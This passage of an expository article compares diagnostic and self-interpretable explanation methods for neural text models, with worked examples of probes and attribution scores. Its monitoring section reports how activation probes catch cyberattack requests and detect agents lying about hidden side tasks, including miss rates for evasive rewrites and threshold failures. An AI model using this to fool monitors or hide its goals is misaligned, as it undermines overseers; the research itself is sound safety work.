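# Diagnostic explanation methods for neural text models, compared with models built to be interpretable

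## Two ways to explain a neural text model

A neural text model is a program that uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn text into an output, such as a label for a review or the next word of a sentence. The constants in that arithmetic are the model's weights. A training procedure sets these millions or billions of weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting model often works very well, but its makers cannot tell why it gives a particular output just by reading the weights. On the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

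Interpretability research, which many authors call "explainability" research, tries to supply the missing account. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) defines explainability as the extent to which someone can present a model's internal mechanics in terms a human understands. Researchers can either examine a finished model with tools that played no part in its training, or design the model from the start so that people can read its computation. The difference is easiest to see by comparison with a model simple enough to need neither approach.

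### A classifier that explains itself

Take the one-line review "The film was not good" and a program that must label it positive or negative. A linear bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs, ignores the order, multiplies each count by that word's weight, and adds everything up together with a constant, the bias. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the score as z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the x's are the counts, the w's the weights and b the bias. This raw score is the logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1, and any score above zero comes out as "positive". Suppose training has produced these weights:

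| Part of the sum | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- |
| the | 0.0 |
| film | +0.1 |
| was | −0.1 |
| not | −0.8 |
| good | +2.0 |
| bias | +0.1 |
| Total | +1.3 |

A score of 1.3 gives a probability of about 0.79, so the classifier wrongly labels the review positive. The contributions explain this error completely because they add up exactly to the score, and they show that "good" outweighed "not".

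Jurafsky and Martin score a longer review using six hand-made features instead of single words. Three positive words add 7.5 to the score, two negative words subtract 10, one "no" subtracts 1.2, three pronouns add 1.5, and the review's length adds 2.93. An exclamation mark would also have added to the score, but the review has none. With the bias, the score is 0.83, which gives a 0.70 probability that the review is positive. Without the length term, the score would be about −2.1. Readers can therefore see from the arithmetic, without a special tool, that with these illustrative weights the classifier classifies the review as positive only because it is long.

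The simple classifier cannot treat "not good" as a unit. An engineer can add a feature for that pair of words, which Jurafsky and Martin call a feature interaction, but language contains too many such interactions for anyone to list. Designing features by hand takes so much work that recent systems learn their own.

### Inside a deep network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of deep network. A transformer handles the review roughly as follows.

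1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here they might simply be "The", "film", "was", "not" and "good".
2. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. In a large model the list has thousands of entries.
3. A stack of layers updates these lists. The list at one position after one layer is the hidden state there. Inside each layer, attention moves information between positions: for "good", it computes a weight for every position that "good" may draw on. The weights are never negative and sum to one, and the layer blends in material from each position in proportion. If much of the weight falls on "not", the new hidden state at "good" can carry the negation. A small non-linear network then transforms each position separately.
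4. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state h, entry by entry, with a learned list W for each possible output y, and adds up the products. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the logit for output y is ℓ_y = h·W_y. A sentiment classifier has two or three possible outputs, while a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary.

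The last step is a weighted sum, as in the bag-of-words classifier, so anyone can print the exact contribution of each entry of h to the logit. But the bag-of-words classifier weights counts of known words, while an entry of h, such as entry 1,302, has no name and depends jointly on all the layers below and potentially on every token in the sentence.

Explaining a network's score by its input words is of limited help. Suppose a network gives "The film was good" a score of +2, "The film was not good" −2, "The film was not" −0.5 and "The film was" 0. A word's contribution to "The film was not good" can be measured by deleting it and seeing how the score changes. Deleting "good" moves the score from −2 to −0.5, so "good" contributes −1.5. Deleting "not" moves it from −2 to +2, so "not" contributes −4. These sum to −5.5, but the two words together change the score of "The film was" by only −2.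 In the bag-of-words classifier, the same procedure would return the weights, which would sum to the words' joint contribution. In this network, "good" has no fixed contribution. It adds 2 to the score of "The film was" but subtracts 1.5 from that of "The film was not", so any single number for it depends on what the sentence is compared with.

Many methods therefore start from the gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when a number at the model's input or inside the model changes by a tiny amount. For the linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the count of "good" is 2.0 everywhere, and it equals the effect of deleting the word. For a deep network, the gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to the current input. Madsen and colleagues point out that people usually want to know the effect of removing a word, which is a large change, and that nothing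 in ordinary training makes the gradient a good guide to that effect. They trace the whole difficulty to the training objective, which rewards correct predictions but does not require hidden states to split into meaningful units or the model to behave sensibly when a word is missing.

### Diagnostic methods and self-interpretable designs

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches by where their readable parts are. In a self-interpretable design ("intrinsic" in the paper), those parts lie on the computation path that produces the output, so changing them directly changes the output. The bag-of-words classifier is self-interpretable because raising the weight of "good" from 2.0 to 3.0 raises the review's score by exactly 1. Deleting a small classifier trained afterwards on a network's hidden states leaves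 the network's outputs unchanged, so this kind of method is diagnostic, or post-hoc.

An intrinsic explanation must use parts of the computation path that the designers built for people to read. Being on the path is not enough, because the hidden states of an ordinary network are also on it, and a family of diagnostic methods works by editing those states and watching the output, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Some hybrid designs route most of a prediction through readable parts and the rest through an unreadable side channel, to protect accuracy. Gao and colleagues count these as intrinsic, with only partial correspondence between explanation and computation.

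Madsen and colleagues ask for more. Their definition of inherent interpretability begins with the path criterion, under the name "nativeness", and adds four conditions:

- Agreement: the explanation must predict how much the logit will change under an intervention before anyone carries it out, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the intervention must be of a sort that training has prepared the model for.
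- Interpretation: the human-readable label must describe what the variable really encodes.
- Coverage: the readable parts must account for a stated minimum share of the prediction, and the designers must report the remainder.

Their own example shows why the path is too weak a test. A variable labelled "sports" may also carry hidden information about gender. The label is then misleading, even though editing the variable changes the output as the explanation predicts. They limit the claim to particular questions about a model, such as which concepts contributed to a logit, and do not promise that every neuron will make sense.

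Other surveys classify models by when the explanation is produced. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, require the network to produce its explanation at the same time as its prediction, and they list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. The two rules usually agree, but they differ for a model that writes a justification alongside its answer. Such a model meets the timing rule even though its answer need not depend on the justification. Surveys also disagree about how to classify attention weights. Lyu and colleagues place the analysis of attention among post-hoc methods, while Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, put attention in the intrinsic column of their overview.

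### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, established the two terms that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce convincing explanations of another model's decisions, because it has learned what people find convincing, but nothing ties those explanations to the other model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case.

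Lyu and colleagues describe two extreme examples of explanations. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Researchers could produce a perfectly plausible explanation by asking people which words matter to them and presenting the answers as the model's, but that explanation would have nothing to do with the model.

The bag-of-words table is a faithful explanation that looks implausible, since no reader would call "The film was not good" positive because it contains "good". The arithmetic proves that the error is in the model, not the explanation. With a deep network, an odd-looking explanation could mean either that the model works in a way people do not or that the explanation is wrong, as Lyu and colleagues note.

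For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg hold that neither human judgement nor the success of people who use the explanations can measure faithfulness. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was random. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, the help an explanation gives people in reaching their goals, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

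Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same rule to self-interpretable designs, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be verified with the tests used for post-hoc methods. Gao and colleagues likewise propose using post-hoc tools to stress-test intrinsic designs. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of faithfulness and define it through whichever test they run. Lyu and colleagues find that different tests often give incompatible results. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

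Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. For the bag-of-words classifier, the global explanation is the full list of weights, and the local explanation is the handful of weights for the words in the review, so the local one can be derived from the global one. But for a deep network, even a thousand accurate explanations of single reviews do not describe the model's general behavior, and knowing in general what its hidden states contain does not show which of that content affected the output for a given review.

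### What "diagnostic" means

The word "diagnostic" has several established meanings in this literature. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small classifiers, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on a network's hidden states to test what information those states held. Such classifiers are also commonly called probes.

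Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) applied the word "diagnostic" to explanation methods in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They score each method on qualities they call "diagnostic properties". To score faithfulness, for example, they mask the words the method ranks highest, a tenth of the text at a time, and record how far the model's performance falls. Sun follows this usage in the phrase "explainability diagnostics".

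Diagnosis can also mean finding out what is wrong with a model. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) presents a method that locates a model's failures by summarizing its errors on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability, at its best, can also find the root cause of failures by showing how the model arrived at the wrong prediction.

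Here, a diagnostic method is any method of examining an already trained model, with or without a probe, even if nobody suspects a fault.

### What people want explanations for

Some researchers want explanations that help answer a scientific question. Hupkes and colleagues asked how a network that receives an arithmetic expression one symbol at a time, such as "(5 − (2 + 3))", computes the result. It might work out each bracket separately and store the intermediate results, or it might keep a running total and remember only whether to add or subtract. Each strategy requires different information in memory at each step, so the team trained classifiers to test whether the hidden states contained that information. The evidence favoured a strategy close to the running total.

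Developers more often look for shortcuts and bugs. In natural language inference, a common test task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "it rains today" follows from "it rains heavily today". Lyu and colleagues note that models do decently on such datasets even when they receive only the second sentence of each pair, which should be impossible. The wording of that sentence alone gave away many of the answers. Developers can't see this kind of flaw in accuracy figures, but an explanation of which words drove the predictions can reveal it.

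An audit before release checks whether a model that behaves well in tests does so for acceptable reasons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published safety assessment, has a section on analyses of the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the methods involved, Anthropic tracked internal features including ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

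Monitoring applies this kind of inspection to a model while it is running. Ji and colleagues list it among the main roles of interpretability. Their representative application is anomaly detection, in which the monitor raises an alarm when something departs from the normal pattern. Anthropic's card reports large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward. A similar monitor could in principle be used on a model in daily use.

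Finally, a person affected by a model's decision, such as an applicant whose résumé the model has screened out, may want reasons. Atanasova and colleagues quote the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation on the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", a phrase that appears in the regulation's preamble, not in its binding articles. The applicant needs an explanation that is both understandable and faithful, while a researcher studying arithmetic in a small network can use one that only specialists can follow.

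### The nine cases

Each of the nine cases below shows a different part of the computation, and researchers have run tests that each explanation could have failed.

| Case | What a person gets to read | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probes | Whether hidden states contain a given property of the text | Diagnostic |
| Input attribution | A score for each input word | Diagnostic |
| Interventions on internals | Which components the output depends on | Diagnostic |
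| Features and circuits | Labelled directions in the hidden states, and the paths between them | Diagnostic |
| Verbalized internal states | A description of a hidden state in ordinary language | Diagnostic |
| Attention weights | How much each position draws on the others | Disputed |
| Select-then-predict models | The words from which the model makes its prediction | Self-interpretable |
| Sparsely connected models | Small wiring diagrams, possible because most connections are zero | Self-interpretable |
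| Concept-based language models | Named concepts and their share in each logit | Self-interpretable |

Attention weights are a borderline case because the model uses them to compute its output. Researchers disagree about whether a large weight on a word means that the word mattered.

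## Training a classifier to find what a model encodes

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, tests whether a trained model's hidden states contain a particular piece of information. For example, a probe can test whether a network has encoded the negation in "The film was not good" by its sixth layer. If a simple classifier can tell negated sentences from others using only that layer's hidden states, they probably contain that information. The procedure has six steps.

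1. Choose a property, such as whether a sentence contains a negation.
2. Collect sentences and label each one for that property.
3. Freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change, and run it on every sentence.
4. Save the hidden state h at one layer and position, for example at the last token.
5. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from h.
6. Test the classifier on sentences that played no part in step 5.

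For a yes-or-no property, the classifier is p = σ(w·h + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. It has the same form as the bag-of-words classifier, with the entries of h in place of the word counts. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and w·h measures how far a given state lies along it. A property with more than two values, such as part of speech, needs one row of weights per value, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers then compare the test accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and often repeat the procedure at every layer.

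### Two strategies for a bracketed sum

Hupkes and colleagues turned to diagnostic classifiers after simpler ways of inspecting their arithmetic network proved insufficient. The network was a gated recurrent unit, a pre-transformer design that carries a single hidden state, here 15 values, from one symbol to the next. It read fully bracketed sums of whole numbers between −10 and 10 and output the answer. The team trained it on sums containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested it on sums of up to nine. The error grew only slowly with length, so the network had evidently learned something about brackets. Plotting the hidden values over time showed two that jumped whenever the calculation switched between adding and subtracting, but such plots miss anything that several values encode jointly.

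So the team tested for the two procedures the network might be following: the recursive strategy, which works out each bracket separately, and the cumulative strategy, which keeps a running total. Both have to store pending operators, but only the recursive one must also set aside earlier results. The sum (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) shows how the values they hold differ:

| After reading | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
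| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| last bracket | −1 | −1 |

The team trained one linear model to predict the recursive values from the hidden states and another to predict the running totals. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the predicted running totals had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the recursive values. A third classifier predicted whether the network was in adding or subtracting mode. It was right at least 98% of the time on sums of up to five numbers and 93% on sums of nine.

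The results fit the cumulative strategy only roughly. The classifiers did very well on sums whose brackets nest to the left, such as ((5 − 2) − 3), and badly on sums that nest to the right. The strategy does not predict this weakness, since it has to store operators for later only when sums nest to the left. The network's own output layer was a linear readout of the same hidden state, so training pushed the final answer, which is also the final running total, into a linearly readable form. The earlier totals were readable too, but this does not establish that the network uses each one to compute the next.

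In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used real sentences to study how a recurrent language model predicts singular or plural verbs, as in "The key to the cabinets is". Such models often make mistakes when a noun between the subject and verb, like "cabinets", differs in number from the subject. The team trained classifiers to predict the coming verb's number from the model's internal states. Using the upper layer's hidden state, the classifiers averaged 90% accuracy on sentences where the model went on to rank the correct verb higher, but only 62% where it ranked the wrong verb higher. Separate classifiers for each word position showed that, in the sentences the model got wrong, the number was already harder to predict at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

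They therefore intervened at the subject by running the trained classifier, comparing its prediction with the correct grammatical number, and moving the hidden state a small step in the direction that reduced the classifier's error. They then let the model continue. It gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of grammatical but nonsensical sentences, up from 70.7%. The method is of little use for repairing a model, because whoever applies it must already know the right answer, but it provides much stronger evidence than classifier accuracy does. If the model did not use the direction the classifier found, moving the hidden state along it would not have changed the verb.

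### What the probe learns by itself

Most probing studies include no such intervention and rely on accuracy alone, which can mislead in two ways. The probe may have learned the property from thousands of labelled examples, with only modest help from the hidden states. Or the hidden states may encode the property clearly even though the model doesn't use it. As Madsen and colleagues put it, a probe shows that "information is decodable, not that the model uses it". Researchers first addressed the problem of what the probe itself learns.

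Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second job that no language model could have prepared it for. Their real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word carries. For the control task they assigned every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so that "film" might always count as a preposition. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

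selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large non-linear one raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so the extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorising. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may arise because words are easier to recognise there, and have little to do with grammar.

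Some papers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task rather trivial. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solver simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy partly reflects the model as well as the probe, because the random tag depends on the word's identity, which hidden states encode. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This was the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite ranking. Control tasks are still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags, and the survey *Understanding AI from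 the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the way to put probe accuracy in context.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a probe has to work to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at p = 0.5, about 0.01 bits at p = 0.99 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01. Alice cannot assume that Bob has a trained probe, so she sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them retrain the same probe on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total cost is

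L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(next block of labels | its hidden states),

where θᵢ stands for the probe after training on the first i blocks. If the hidden states set out the property clearly, a few examples are enough to learn it, and nearly all the later blocks are cheap to send.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. ELMo therefore encodes the random tags better if judged by accuracy, but description length gives the opposite ranking, since the real tags took 173 kilobits to describe and the random ones 302. One layer up, the gap widened to 96 kilobits against 515. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with ten probe configurations. The ranking by accuracy was wrong in eight of them, and the ranking by description length was wrong in none. More recently,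 *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) used such a probe.

### Information the model does not use

A short description length means that a property is easy to extract, but it does not show whether the model extracts it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training natural language inference models on data where one property, tense, could not help predict the answer. From a large dataset of sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense never varied. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs of mixed tense.

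Probes predicted tense about equally well from networks trained only on past-tense sentences and from networks trained on mixed tenses. For a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings with which the networks started. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, both figures fell to about 63%, which is still above chance and nearly the same for both.

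The automatic sorting by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so tense may not have been quite constant. A synthetic version of the test avoided this problem. Its "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and one followed from another if both began with the same letter. The team inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. Probes still detected the c well above chance, although less well in smaller networks. Ravichander and colleagues infer that models pick up properties incidentally, and that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

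Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked the question of an existing model by deleting the property and measuring the damage. The model was BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. To delete a property, they fit a linear probe for it and subtract from every hidden state its component along the probe's direction. For a single direction w, the new state is

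h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

so that w·h′ = 0 and this probe has nothing left to read. They fit a fresh probe to the new states, remove its directions too, and continue until no linear probe does more than one point better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from what remains. Since removing any directions at all may do harm, they also remove the same number of random directions as a control.

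| Property | Probe accuracy (and guessing) | Word prediction, untouched | Random directions removed | Property removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

BERT's word prediction depends heavily on part of speech. When that information was removed, predictions of small grammatical words suffered most, and in one sentence BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and". A probe can identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than chance, yet removing information about them did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed word prediction, although six properties are too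 few to say much about the general relationship.

The result for phrase boundaries applies to BERT's final hidden states, with the target word visible in the input. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, deleting information about phrase ends lowered word-prediction accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. Earlier layers may well use the boundaries more. The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find. After part-of-speech information was deleted from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers recovered much of it. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure had to remove 738 directions. Removing that many random directions already reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so the further fall to 7.1% is hard to interpret.

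Many researchers now find directions without fitting a classifier, by averaging the hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that a probe's capacity to memorise is then no longer the main concern, but that a control is still needed. The paper uses two controls, one with shuffled labels and one with random directions.

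### Probes as monitors

Whether a model uses the information a probe finds matters much less to a company that wants to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The company needs a score that rises when such a request arrives, even if the model doesn't draw on the same information when writing its answer. The probe must still be able to read that information in text unlike its training examples. Probes are attractive for this job because they add little computation. The model already computes its hidden states, so the only extra work is running the probe.

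*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to misuse probes in the company's public Gemini models. The researchers trained probes to recognise cyberattack requests from the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest one scores every token with a linear probe and averages the scores. It failed almost completely on very long prompts, where a short harmful request had little effect on the average because it was surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

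| | Averaging linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten to evade detection, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

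The windowed probe performs almost as well overall as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, partly because the weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It misses more than two in five requests from attackers who adapt. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the two classifiers together, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model. This combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

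Deception is harder to detect, since whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states across several layers and many tokens, which makes it much more complex than the linear classifier of 2017. They used their probes to monitor AI agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

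They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. On one set of agent tasks, the best probe reached 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions as text. The text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt, while the hidden states may carry traces of the instruction to misbehave. Those traces alone cannot explain the result, because the innocent cases included steps taken before the side task began.

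A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a probe can detect what the text doesn't reveal. It used two models that deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell from the text which denial is false. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%, detecting 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. However, the training data are largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning. On long agent runs, the probes also raised false alarms unless the inserted question explicitly named the hidden side task.

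A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and an alarm uses only one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 bad cases at the threshold meant to allow a 5% false alarm rate. Thresholds meant to allow a 10% rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on new data. The problem is worse for agents, because the monitor can raise a false alarm at any step of a task. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 50-step task would have about a 40% chance of at least one.

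Developers also keep updating the underlying models, and further training isn't guaranteed to keep the hidden states aligned with an old probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares ways to detect when an update has broken a probe's threshold. Testing whether the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones missed most of the damaging updates. Testing for any general shift in the data caught most of them, but also flagged about half of the harmless updates. The most useful check was simply to run a trusted set of benign prompts through the updated model and estimate how many the probe would now flag.

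## Scoring how much each input word mattered

A probe can show that a hidden state contains a negation, but someone examining a mislabelled review usually wants to know which words caused the mistake. Input attribution methods give each word a score for its part in one output. In the bag-of-words classifier, those scores are the terms of the sum. A deep network has no such terms, so researchers have to construct the scores, and different methods often give different scores for the same network and sentence. Atanasova and colleagues compared six of these methods across three tasks and three kinds of network.

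### Six ways to compute a score

Let f(x) be the model's score for one output, such as the logit for "positive", and let xᵢ be the embedding of word i. Gradient saliency computes gᵢ, the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ. This has one entry for every entry of the embedding, often hundreds, so it still has to become a single number. One option is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

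sᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖₂.

The norm is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers it. Taking the mean of the entries keeps a sign, but positive and negative entries then cancel. Input times gradient gets a signed score from the dot product

sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ,

which extends the local slope in a straight line to estimate how much f would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero.

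The slope at x can be almost flat even when the word mattered, because a confident network's output hardly reacts to tiny changes. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), therefore averages the gradient over m points on the straight line from a baseline input b to x:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m.

The baseline stands for missing information, and for text the paper suggests a vector of zeros. As m grows, the sum of the scores approaches f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

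The other three methods run the model on altered texts and need no gradients. Occlusion removes or replaces one word at a time:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i).

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed for any classifier, makes many copies of the text with random words missing and fits a linear model to the network's outputs on them. If zᵢ is 1 when copy z keeps word i and 0 when it doesn't, LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

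Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]²,

where π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weight wᵢ is the word's score.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to models under the name SHAP. Start from an empty text, add the words one at a time in every possible order, and average the change each word makes when it arrives. For n words this gives

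φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of the other words. Shapley values are also complete. A 20-word sentence has more than a million subsets, so practical versions sample some of them.

### One word with two signs

Suppose a sentiment model scores the empty text 0, "not" −0.5, "good" +2 and "not good" −1.5. What did "good" contribute to the −1.5?

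Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so occlusion gives "good" a value of −1.0. Deleting "not" instead raises the score to +2, so "not" gets −3.5. Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, for an average of +0.5. "Not" adds −0.5 if it comes first and −3.5 if it comes second, for an average of −2.0.

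The gradient methods also need scores for words that are only partly present. The simplest function that fits all four texts is f = −0.5p + 2q − 3pq, where p stands for "not" and q for "good", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). At p = q = 1, the slopes for p and q are −3.5 and −1.0, the same values as in occlusion. Their averages along the straight line from p = q = 0 to p = q = 1 are −2.0 and +0.5, the same values as in the Shapley calculation. A real network could match the four scores and still behave quite differently when words are partly present.

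| Method | "not" | "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| Input times gradient | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| Shapley values | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| LIME, all four texts weighted equally | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| LIME, weights 1, ½ and ¼ for no, one and two missing words | −2.5 | 0.0 |

LIME's scores can fall anywhere between those of the other two methods. They approach occlusion's scores as the weight on the empty text goes to zero.

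These numbers are all correct. Occlusion measures how deleting the word from this particular text would change the score. The Shapley value measures what the word adds on average across this text and all the shorter ones, including "good" on its own. A writer who wants to know whether cutting "good" would raise the review's score should use occlusion, because the sign of the Shapley value would give the wrong answer here.

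### Testing six methods on five properties

Atanasova and colleagues chose three datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label. The largest, e-SNLI, has 549,367 sentence pairs for training on natural language inference, typically about 27 tokens long. The second has 1,399 movie reviews for training, each roughly 835 tokens long, and the third has 21,983 tweets for training, labelled by sentiment. On each dataset, they trained a convolutional network (which looks at short windows of words), an LSTM (a recurrent network) and BERT. They trained five copies of each model from different random starts and kept five untrained copies with random weights for comparison.

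They tested the plain gradient, input times gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients inside the network. Each of these came in two versions, one reduced with the L2 norm and one with the mean. Occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values completed the set. The study did not include integrated gradients. The five properties were:

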